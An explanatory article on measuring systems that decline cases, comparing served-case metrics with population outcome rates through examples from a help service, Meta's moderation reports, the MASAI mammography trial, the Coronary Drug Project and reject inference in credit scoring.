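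Records of what happened to declined cases afterward usually measure something slightly different from what would have happened if the system had accepted them. If a rejected loan applicant borrowed elsewhere, the other lender may have offered different terms, and it also chose whom to accept. A declined user who doesn't return may have solved the problem or given up.

Some decisions make the later record misleading. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, but the death doesn't show whether they would have woken up. If the hospital records it as a failure to recover, a model trained on the records will learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

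### Asking experts what would have happened

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients at one US medical centre between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. It was unknowable for the other 1,429, because life support had ended for 867, and 562 had organ failure or another arrest before anyone could tell whether their brain would recover.

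Experts in an earlier study had read anonymised summaries of the 1,429 cases and estimated each patient's chance of waking and surviving if treatment had continued. Three to five experts rated each patient on a seven-step scale, from no chance to more than 50%. Most ratings were 1% or lower. Shen and colleagues converted each rating to a probability, generally the top of its range, and averaged the ratings for each patient.

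They then trained models with different amounts of weight on the experts' estimates. For patients with known outcomes, they calculated each model's AUC and Brier score. For the others, they measured the average gap between each model's prediction and the experts' estimate.

| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
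| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models had similar AUCs, but the first predicted a much higher chance of recovery for patients with unknown outcomes than the experts did. A hospital that compared only AUCs would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal when doctors and families are deciding whether to continue treatment.

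Agreeing more closely with the experts made the models much less accurate on known outcomes. About 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, so a model that gave every one of them a 68% chance would have a Brier score of 0.218. Both models that used the experts' estimates had worse scores than that. The one that gave those estimates the most weight lowered its predictions for almost everyone, including patients who did recover.

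There are at least two explanations for the gap between the first model and the experts. The patients with unknown outcomes may have been worse off in ways that the experts could see in the case summaries but the model's short list of features left out. Or the experts may share the pessimism that led other doctors to withdraw treatment. The data can't distinguish between the two, and Shen and colleagues say that closer agreement with the experts doesn't mean a model's estimates of the chance of recovery are correct.

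An operator that relies on expert estimates can test them by mixing in cases with known outcomes, without telling the experts which ones. If the experts give a group of patients a 10% chance of recovery and 30% recover, they are too pessimistic about that group. Good results would be only partly reassuring, because experts may judge served cases more accurately than unserved ones. The help service could check more directly by asking staff to predict how the model would do on declined requests, then comparing their predictions with the 100 answers from the random audit.

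## How should a population metric be defined?

Once the operator of the help service knows how its declined requests ended, it still has to decide what counts as a case, how long to wait for an outcome and how bad a wrong answer is. These choices can change which version looks better, so the operator should write them down before seeing any results.

### A procedure

1. Name the population and the period, for example every request that arrives in March.
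2. Fix the cohort (the list of cases that make up the denominator) before any selection step. No case leaves the list later.
3. List every final state a case can reach, including refused, abandoned and unknown.
4. Give each state a value.
5. Add up the values and divide by the size of the whole cohort.
6. If some outcomes are unknown, repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values those cases could have, and report the range.
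7. Show coverage and the served-case rate beside the result.
8. Repeat the calculation for each group of users.

The cohort needs a unit, such as requests or people. Suppose the service turns someone away twice, then answers when they rephrase the request on their third attempt. Coverage for this user is one in three if the operator counts requests and 100% if it counts people. Counting people is usually closer to what the service is for, but it hides the two failed attempts, so the operator could also report the average number of attempts per person.

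The metric should also set a deadline for outcomes. If the operator scores March's requests on 1 April and leaves out those still open, it will mostly leave out hard requests and those that arrived late in the month. To avoid this, the operator can give every request the same time, such as 30 days from arrival. Requests still open after that stay in the denominator as unsolved or unknown, under a rule chosen in advance.

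### Both versions in one table

In this table, the fallback solves half the requests that each version declines. Some of the users whose requests it doesn't solve give up before it replies.

| | Value | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the cohort | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered, right | 1 | 720 | 540 |
| Answered, wrong | 0 | 180 | 60 |
| Declined, fallback solved it | 1 | 50 | 200 |
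| Declined, fallback failed | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| Declined, user gave up waiting | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Outcome unknown | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Population outcome rate | | 77% | 74% |
| Coverage | | 90% | 60% |
| Served-case rate | | 80% | 90% |

Version 1 is 3 points ahead, and the identity for coverage, served-case rate and fallback gives the same result. But the result depends on the value assigned to each outcome. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, version 1 averages (770 − 180) / 1,000 = 0.59 and version 2 averages (740 − 60) / 1,000 = 0.68, so version 2 is better.

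The two versions tie when a wrong answer scores −0.25, because 770 − 45 and 740 − 15 both equal 725. Staff who can't agree on an exact value may still agree that a wrong answer should score lower than that, which is enough to choose version 2. Designers of AI benchmarks face a similar choice when they decide how to score an abstention.

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines the total impact of violating content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. Views are easy to count, but impact is hard to measure. The company asked how anyone could put a percentage on the difference between seeing hate speech and seeing graphic violence.

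Unknown outcomes can also change the comparison. Suppose staff can't reach a fifth of the users whom each version declined (20 for version 1 and 80 for version 2), and the fallback solved the problem for half of the rest. Version 1's rate is between 76% and 78%, and version 2's is between 70% and 78%. Version 1 is probably better, but the operator can't be certain.

Dropping the users whom staff couldn't reach would give single figures of 77.6% and 76.1%. If the fallback also solved half of the missing cases, dropping them would halve the gap between the versions. The omission would raise version 2's figure more because it would remove more of that version's declined requests from the denominator.

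The overall rate can also hide large differences between types of request. As in the earlier example, suppose version 2 gets 432 of 500 simple requests right and declines 50, and gets 108 of 500 complex requests right and declines 350. If the fallback solves half of the declined requests of each type, the population outcome rates are 91% for simple requests and 57% for complex ones. The gap is about 35 points, compared with 24 points on served requests.

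### Removed posts and viewed posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes both kinds of metric for its content moderation. Its served-case metric is the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this as the number of pieces of content it found and acted on before users reported them, divided by the total number it acted on. A hateful post that nobody catches counts in neither number.

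Prevalence is the share of all content views that are of violating content. To estimate it, Meta samples views, and reviewers label the content in them. For some types of violation, it samples more heavily where violations are more likely. It publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit if the violation is very rare. Facebook (2019) explained that it chose prevalence partly because the measure includes content nobody detected or reported.

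The proactive rate can change even if detection doesn't. Meta gives the example of spammers sharing 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If the software catches the link before any user reports it, the proactive rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards.

In October 2021, several news organisations reported on internal Facebook documents. The Washington Post (2021) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds, while an internal estimate showed it was removing less than 5% of all hate speech. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a senior engineer estimated in 2019 that automated systems removed posts that accounted for just 2% of hate speech views. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.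 CNN (2021) reported similar figures as shares of the content itself, though the Journal's account suggests that they were shares of views.

Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, objected to this account in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He wrote that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that the most important measure was prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000.

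All these figures could be correct at once. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. Software finds and removes 388 of them, and user reports lead to the removal of 12 more. The proactive rate is 388 out of 400, or 97%, although the company has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. Prevalence can still be 0.05% if people see far more ordinary posts than hateful ones.

Prevalence can therefore be low even if the software misses most hate speech, because hate speech may be a small part of what people post, or the company may show doubtful posts to fewer people, as Rosen says it does. Prevalence measures the result of the company's whole system, while the internal estimates measured how much the automated removals contributed.

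The Journal also reported that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes inflated the software's apparent success. In the example above, if user reports led to 4 removals instead of 12, the proactive rate would rise from 97% to 99% with no improvement in the software.

Meta still publicises the proactive rate. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026) reports that the company acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026, and found over 97% of them proactively. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

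Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* describes an internal document from December 2024, which estimated that users were shown 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. That figure can't be compared directly with the 159 million, because one ad can be shown many times. The scale of the problem can't be inferred from the 92% either. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, no platform publicly reports the prevalence of scams, and in 2023 Meta found it had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid user reports. A scam that stays up after a valid report doesn't lower the proactive rate, because the rate covers only content that Meta acted on.

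For other kinds of content, Meta does publish prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these figures for Facebook:

| Type of content | Prevalence, last quarter of 2025 | Prevalence, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise to events in the world. Changes in labelling can also affect the measure. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

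In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If those tools miss the same posts as the moderation software, the published figure will be too low. Having people label a random part of the sample would help detect this error.

Small changes in prevalence can also hide large changes for particular groups. According to *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced in January 2025 that it would rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's prevalence figure for bullying and harassment was 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, compared with 0.06–0.07% in late 2024.

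Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report that counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers. Threatening comments rose from 1,800 before Meta reduced moderation to 7,600 afterwards, and bullying comments rose from 15,700 to 39,900. These counts could have risen partly because lawmakers received more comments overall. To check, an auditor would need the share of comments to lawmakers that were abusive.

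### Cancers found and cancers missed

In breast screening, radiologists read mammograms and call some women back for further tests. The cancer yield is the share of those women who turn out to have cancer. It is a form of precision and a served-case metric, so it doesn't count cancers in women who weren't called back. Some of these cancers appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening but before the next one is due.

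Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report both outcomes of screening for MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of mammogram reading. In one group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

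| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancer yield among women called back | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the yield was 1.19 times as high with AI as without it. In this trial, radiologists using AI also called back more women and found more cancers. But a programme can also raise its yield by calling back fewer women and finding fewer cancers. If the group without AI had called back only its 500 most suspicious cases and found 200 cancers, its yield would have been 40%, but it would have missed 62 of the cancers it actually found.

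The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This ruled out a 20% increase, which was the criterion the researchers had set for treating AI-supported screening as no worse than the standard method. But the range includes no difference, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Most of its rise came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity but doesn't reduce the interval cancer rate, so the interval rate is a better check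 on whether screening is catching dangerous cancers in time.

Even perfect reading of the mammograms wouldn't bring that rate to zero. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images from 46 women who later had interval cancers and classified 41% of the images as true negatives, meaning they still found nothing to act on.

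Interval cancers also take up to two years to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which compared how many cancers were found and how many women were called back in each group. A hospital that adopted AI would likewise know how many cancers it was finding long before it knew its interval cancer rate.

The final analysis left out 19 of the women. If all 19 had been in the AI group and had interval cancers, that group's rate would have been 1.90 per 1,000 instead of 1.55, putting it above the rate without AI. When an outcome is this rare, a few missing participants can reverse the comparison in the worst case. But at the trial's rates, we'd expect far fewer than one interval cancer among 19 women, so a reader can reasonably discount the worst case here.

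### Patients who took the drug and patients assigned to it

In clinical trials, some patients stop taking their assigned treatment. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the treatment plan. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, whatever treatment they went on to take.

The Coronary Drug Project, a US trial that reported these results in 1980, shows how different the answers can be. It gave men with heart disease either clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or a placebo. The table shows how many died within five years.

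| | Clofibrate | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least 80% of their capsules | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Took less than 80% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
| Everyone assigned | 20.0% | 20.9% |

A researcher who compared the men who reliably took clofibrate with everyone on placebo would conclude that the drug cut deaths by 28%. But the men who reliably took the placebo did just as well. They were probably healthier to begin with, or looked after themselves better in other ways. When everyone assigned to each group was counted, the death rates differed by less than one percentage point, which chance could easily explain.

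A deployed service can copy this method by assigning users to versions at random and keeping everyone in the analysis, including those a version declines to serve and those who leave. This prevents a version from looking better just because its dissatisfied users are missing. The operator still has to find out what happened to the people who left.

Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering a treatment, which can be much smaller than the effect of taking it. If many patients in both groups stop their treatments, two drugs can look equally good when one is better. This is a particular risk in trials that aim to show a new treatment is no worse than an old one, so researchers often report a per-protocol analysis as well.

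ICH E9(R1), the international guidance for drug trials, asks researchers to state in advance how they will treat events such as a patient stopping the drug. They can use the patient's eventual outcome even if the patient stopped, count stopping as a failure, or estimate what would have happened if the patient had continued. An operator has similar options for a declined request. Using the eventual outcome gives the population outcome rate, and estimating what the model would have done on declined requests gives its accuracy on the population.

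### Who belongs to the population?

People may disagree about which cases a system is meant to help. Suppose 100 of the help service's requests were spam, and both versions declined all of them. Leaving spam out is reasonable and reduces the population to 900 requests. Before any fallback, version 1 solves 80% of these and version 2 solves 60%.

If the operator instead labels every declined request "out of scope" and excludes it, the rates return to the served-case rates of 80% and 90%. The person who decides what is in scope should therefore see each request but not what the system did with it. If people still disagree about the scope, the operator can calculate the metric under each definition. The choice matters less if the same version performs better under all of them.

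The boundary also matters when a system can move harm from one place to another. Reuters (2025) reports that Taiwan required Meta to verify its advertisers, and Meta's tests found that verification reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in markets that required it. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, it showed the same ads more often to users elsewhere. According to an internal document, the harm would move with the ads. A metric limited to Taiwan would show the improvement there but not the additional scam ads in other countries.

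### People who never arrive

Unlike the help service, most real services don't hear from everyone they are meant to help, so they need an outside source, such as a survey or a register of eligible people. Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate drug use that Oakland's police hadn't recorded.

Suppose another service receives requests from 1,000 people, and 770 of them get their problem solved. In a random survey, 200 people had the kind of problem it handles, and 160 of them contacted the service. This suggests that about 80% of the people who need the service contact it, so about 1,000 / 0.8 = 1,250 people need it.

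The outcome rate for these 1,250 people is 62% if none of the 250 who stayed away solved their problem, and 82% if all of them did. The number 1,250 is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 1,170 to 1,340 for a sample of 200 people. Asking the 40 people in the sample who never contacted the service how their problem ended can narrow the 62% to 82% range.

Surveys also have selection steps, since some people don't respond and others forget or hide a problem. If no survey or register is available, the operator can report the outcome rate only for people who contacted the service, and should label it that way.

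Meta's prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but exclude private conversations. They also miss people who left because of abuse, since those people no longer contribute any views.

### Systems that are designed to abstain

A model that passes hard cases to a specialist may look bad if an evaluator counts only the model's own right answers. The population outcome rate avoids this because it also includes the cases the specialist solves.

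An evaluator can judge a component fairly by comparing the whole process with and without it. The MASAI trial did this for AI: radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, but only one group used the software. The results apply to that combination of software and radiologists, so they don't show how the software would perform alone or with less experienced staff.

Rosen defends Facebook's low rate of automatic removal in a similar way. He writes that the company removes posts automatically only when it is very confident, because a lower threshold would remove more posts by people who describe or condemn hate speech. It can show doubtful posts to fewer people or send them to reviewers. This is a good reason to judge the company by prevalence, but an engineer improving the software still needs to know what share of hate speech it catches.

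### Gaming the metric

An operator can also raise a population metric by answering every request, even if more of the answers are wrong. Suppose a new model answers all 1,000 requests and gets 750 right. If wrong answers score 0, it scores 75%, slightly above the 74% for version 2 with a fallback that solves half of the declined requests. But the new model gives 250 wrong answers, while version 2 gives 60. If each wrong answer scores −1 instead, the new model averages 0.50 and version 2 averages 0.68.

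Subtracting points for harm helps only if the operator records the harm. An operator that counts a request as solved whenever the user doesn't return will also count requests from people who gave up. It should check a random sample of users who didn't return, and count a request as solved only if the outcome meets a standard set before anyone saw the results.

Operators can also improve the particular cases that an outsider checks. Japanese regulators used searches of Meta's public Ad Library to test how well the company was tackling scams. According to Reuters, Meta staff identified the most popular search terms, searched for them repeatedly and deleted ads that appeared fraudulent. Internal documents described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads. After a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

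Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. The deletions probably protected some users. But once Meta was cleaning up the results of regulators' searches, those results no longer represented all the ads people saw.

A regulator could make this harder by drawing its own random sample of ad views and keeping the selection secret until the period ended. The sample has to be random. *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (Fox Business, 2026) describes a test in which the Anti-Defamation League, an advocacy group, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram, which removed 19. The result raises doubts about how Instagram handles reports, but researchers chose the items, so it can't be used to estimate how much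 hateful content the platform removes overall.

### When the served-case metric is the right one

The served-case rate of 90% is the best estimate of how likely an answer from version 2 is to be right for someone who has just received one to a typical request. The population outcome rate of 74% would be more useful to someone who hasn't yet sent a request and is deciding whether to rely on the service. Similarly, a woman whom the MASAI radiologists called back after AI-supported screening had about a 30% chance of having cancer, and that figure would help her more than the number of interval cancers per 1,000 women.

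Served-case metrics also matter when a system imposes decisions on people. Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the share of content it acted on that broke the rules. Meta's report for the first half of 2026 gives averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven or twelve of these actions was a mistake.

Wrongful removals look negligible when they are measured as a share of all posts. In a statement quoted in Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*, Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is low largely because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. A user deciding whether to appeal, or a manager deciding how many people should review appeals, needs to know what share of removals are wrong.

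## Can training correct for outcomes that were never observed?

A population metric can show that a model does badly on the cases the system turns away. Improving the model on those cases is a separate problem, because the operator still has few or no outcomes from them to train on.

Missing outcomes often harm training less than evaluation. If outcomes are missing at random, two applicants with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not the lender accepted them, so a model can learn that risk from the accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues note that logistic regression doesn't need a correction in this case. In the earlier example of simple and complex requests, the served requests would give the right accuracy for each type (96% and 72%), but their overall average of 90% would still be wrong. Training goes wrong when refusals depended on unrecorded information, or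 when the model must extrapolate to kinds of cases that were never accepted.

### Assigning outcomes to rejected applicants

Lenders call their attempts to correct for unobserved outcomes "reject inference". In the basic form, the lender assigns an outcome to each rejected applicant, adds these applicants to the training data and fits a new scorecard.

The crudest correction labels every rejected applicant as a default, which is correct only if the lender never turned away a good borrower. At Monedo, which approved some loans at random, roughly 16% to 27% of rejected applicants would have repaid. These labels also train the new scorecard to repeat the old one's rejections.

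In the hard cutoff method, a lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and labels every rejected applicant above a chosen risk as a default. Suppose the model gives each of 100 rejected applicants a 60% chance of default. A 50% cutoff labels all 100 as defaults, although the scores imply about 60. The method assumes that the model is accurate for people unlike those it was trained on, and any mistake enters the training data as if it were an observed outcome.

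Parcelling divides rejected applicants into bands by score and labels a random share of each band as defaults. In the example, it would label about 60 of the 100 as defaults. The lender can raise that number to, say, 72 if it believes rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. This can allow for unrecorded reasons for refusal, but only if the lender guesses the right increase, and it has no outcomes to check the guess against.

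### Heckman's correction and reweighting

Heckman's two-step method corrects for selection without assigning outcomes to rejected applicants. It first models which applicants the lender accepts, then uses the result to adjust a model of which applicants default. It can handle outcomes that are missing not at random, but versions for yes-or-no outcomes assume that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution. It also does badly when acceptance and default are closely related, as they usually are if the old scorecard was accurate. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, it beat their method only when staff overruled more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

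Reweighting can correct the training data the same way it corrects a metric. It needs the same two conditions, missing at random and overlap, so it fails here too when there is a hard cutoff.

### Self-learning with safeguards

Self-learning also starts with a model trained on accepted applicants. The lender uses it to label only the rejected applicants whose scores are most clearly good or bad, retrains on the larger data set, and repeats. But the model can give extreme scores to applicants unlike those it was trained on and be wrong, and later rounds then train on those wrong labels.

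Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version, bias-aware self-learning:

1. **Filtering.** An algorithm trained on accepted applicants measures how similar each rejected applicant is to them. The lender drops the least similar, whose predicted outcomes are the least reliable, and the most similar, who would add little information.
2. **Labelling.** In each round, a logistic regression scores a random sample of the remaining applicants. The lender labels only those with extreme scores, and labels more of them bad than good, because rejected applicants default more often. From a sample of 1,000, it might label the safest 20 as good and the riskiest 40 as bad. The score limits from the first round then stay fixed.
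3. **Training.** A more flexible model, built from many decision trees, learns from the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
4. **Stopping.** After each round, the lender uses Bayesian evaluation to estimate the new scorecard's performance on all applicants. It stops when the estimate no longer improves, when no remaining applicant has an extreme enough score, or after a set number of rounds.

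The method uses logistic regression for labelling because its probabilities are better calibrated and less often extreme. Logistic regression can also extend a trend beyond the range of the accepted applicants, which decision trees can't do, though the trend may not hold there.

Bias-aware self-learning is designed to leave much of the selection bias in place. In the simulations, labelling a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants improved the scorecard. Trying to remove all the bias made scorecards worse, because it added too many wrong labels.

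### Results on randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues compared these methods on Monedo's data, training on past applications and testing on the 1,967 randomly approved loans. The last column gives the bad rate among the applicants each scorecard ranks safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. "Bivariate probit" is a version of Heckman's method for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among the safest applicants |
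|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman's two steps, with decision trees | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the corrections made little difference, and two did a lot of harm. The hard cutoff and parcelling slightly improved the AUC but would have led to slightly more defaults among accepted applicants. Bias-aware self-learning did best on both measures, with about 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans than training that ignored rejected applicants.

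The study reports that this advantage is statistically significant, but its 100 trials resample the same 1,967 loans, so they can't show whether the method would also do better at another lender. In the simulated market, where the researchers knew every outcome, training only on accepted applicants raised the bad rate by about 6 percentage points, and their method removed about a quarter of that increase. It helped mainly when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants.

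### Choosing a method without a random sample

A lender with no randomly approved loans can test methods only on accepted applicants, and could easily pick the worst method in the table. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier version of self-learning on the same loans. Labelling all rejected applicants as bad raised the AUC on accepted applicants from 0.730 to 0.733 but lowered it on the random sample from 0.801 to 0.680. Across 28 versions of self-learning, the correlation between performance on accepted applicants and on the random sample was practically zero.

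The 2019 study proposes a measure called "kickout" for lenders in this position. From a sample of past borrowers with known outcomes, the lender selects those its existing scorecard would accept. It then mixes in rejected applicants, applies the corrected scorecard at the same acceptance rate, and checks which of the selected borrowers are no longer accepted. Kickout is the share of bad borrowers dropped minus the share of good borrowers dropped. If the existing scorecard accepted 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, and the corrected scorecard drops five of each, kickout is 25% − 6.25%, or about 19%.

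The lender doesn't need to know how the replacements would have turned out, but it has to assume that rejected applicants are riskier on average than accepted ones. Among the 28 versions, kickout had a 0.41 correlation with performance on the random sample. Kickout is a far better guide than testing on accepted applicants, but a lender relying on it would still often pick the wrong version.

### Is it better to correct evaluation or training?

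Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can gain more from correcting evaluation than from correcting training. Their simulated lender underestimated its bad rate by about 20 points when it tested on accepted applicants, compared with the 6 points it lost by training on them. Poor guesses about unobserved outcomes may also do less harm in evaluation, because errors about individual applicants can cancel out in an average, whereas a wrong training label affects the scores of all similar applicants.

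The financial comparison is less clear. For an average loan of $375, with half the money lost on a default, the study estimates a gain of $2.97 per loan from better training and $29.27 from better evaluation, about ten times as much. But the study's maximum gains per dollar lent are 2.07 cents from training and 5.67 cents from evaluation. On a $375 loan, these come to about $8 and $21, which makes the gain from evaluation less than three times as large.

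The gain from correcting evaluation also depends on the lender being free to choose a more profitable acceptance rate. A lender whose capital fixes how many loans it can make doesn't have that choice, but would still benefit if correcting training produced a scorecard that ranks applicants better. It still makes sense for most lenders to correct evaluation first, because they need a trustworthy estimate to tell whether a training correction has helped.

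### Labels from experts who agree

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes labelling rejected cases as bad only where experts almost never disagree, which is less risky than labelling all of them that way. The operator first trains a model to predict whether staff would accept a case, since the records show that decision for every case. If the predicted chance of acceptance is below 5%, the outcome is unlikely to be observed, so the operator adds the case to the training data with the experts' verdict as its label. The remaining cases all have some chance of an observed outcome, so the operator can then reweight them.

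The paper tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and for the calls they investigate, the records show whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could confidently predict very few of the decisions not to investigate.

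The method did help in a second test, which used partly artificial outcomes. The researchers had constructed those outcomes so that the confident decisions not to investigate were always right. The test therefore shows that a model can learn from experts who are right, but not how often experts who agree are right.

### Retraining for the worst case

The retraining method that Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigns an unseen case a range for the chance of a good outcome, from *l* to *u*, rather than a single outcome. This range can be as wide as 0 to 1.

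The method trains on accepted cases in the usual way. For a rejected case, let *L*₀ be the model's loss if the outcome is bad, and Δ the extra loss if it is good (Δ can be negative). The expected loss changes in a straight line as the chance of a good outcome rises, so it is highest at one end of the range. The method replaces the unknown loss with

*L*₀ + log(*e*^(*l*Δ) + *e*^(*u*Δ))

which is a smooth function that always lies above the worse of the two ends.

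In the earlier one-parameter example, every case would turn out well, but the system accepts only 10% of them. Retraining on accepted cases moved θ from 0.1 to 3, while the best value with full information was 0. The worst-case method, with a range of 0 to 1 for every rejected case, gives θ ≈ 0.105. The estimated chance of a good outcome for rejected cases stays at 47% instead of falling to 4.7%, and the loss on the population is 0.737 instead of 2.749. The method prevents falsely confident predictions about rejected cases, but the system still rejects them, so nobody is better served.

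### How close it stays to the full-information model

For logistic regression, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one round of their method ends within

(*R* / γ) × *w*

of the parameters that retraining on every outcome would give. *R* is an upper limit on the size of a case's features, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and *w* is the average width of the ranges, counting accepted cases as zero. If the system rejects 40% of cases and knows nothing about them, *w* is 0.4. If the average range for a rejected case is only 10 points wide, *w* is 0.04 and the limit is ten times tighter.

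Over many rounds, the bound on the distance from the stable full-information model approaches the largest one-round gap divided by 1 − η. Here η is the ratio εβ/γ from the earlier convergence theorem, and it must be below 1. If η is 0.5, the bound approaches twice the largest one-round gap. The proof shows only that the method stays within this distance, not that it settles on a single model.

To narrow the ranges, the operator needs to know how quickly the chance of a good outcome can change between similar cases. Suppose the chance of repaying changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If a rejected applicant is two units away from an accepted applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, the rejected applicant's chance is at least 40%. If the rejected applicant is also three units away from another accepted applicant with a 50% chance, the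 rejected applicant's chance is at most 95%.

The paper tests this in a simulated lending market based on US credit score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Each decision changes applicants' credit scores, and the training also penalises a gap between the average scores the model gives Black and white applicants. The ranges for rejected applicants soon narrowed to about 10 points and eventually to 8. The final model's distance from the full-information model was 0.212, smaller than that of any alternative, and its loss was similar. A doubly robust method became unstable, probably because the fixed threshold left no overlap.

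These results assume that the lender knows the maximum rate of change, which was 0.15 in the simulation. Using a value 50% too high increased the distance to 0.282 without changing the loss. A value 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the ranges may then exclude the truth, so the guarantee no longer holds.

With a fixed threshold, the lender can't learn this rate from accepted applicants alone, because two markets could look identical above the threshold and differ below it. So unless experts can supply the rate, the lender still has to accept some applicants at random. The researchers estimated the rate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and got 0.287, nearly twice the true value. The distance rose to 0.363, although the loss increased by only 0.001.

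### When doctors test some groups less than others

In the hospital records that Chang and Wiens study, an untested patient appears as healthy, and doctors test some groups less than others. Their method estimates the missing diagnoses and the doctors' testing habits together, using expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting a model. It starts with one model of disease risk, trained on tested patients, and another that predicts who gets a test from their features and group. It then repeats two steps:

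1. Keep the results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the current model's estimated risk as a label.
2. Retrain the risk model on these labels, with an added penalty if the estimated risk multiplied by the chance of a test doesn't fit the recorded result.

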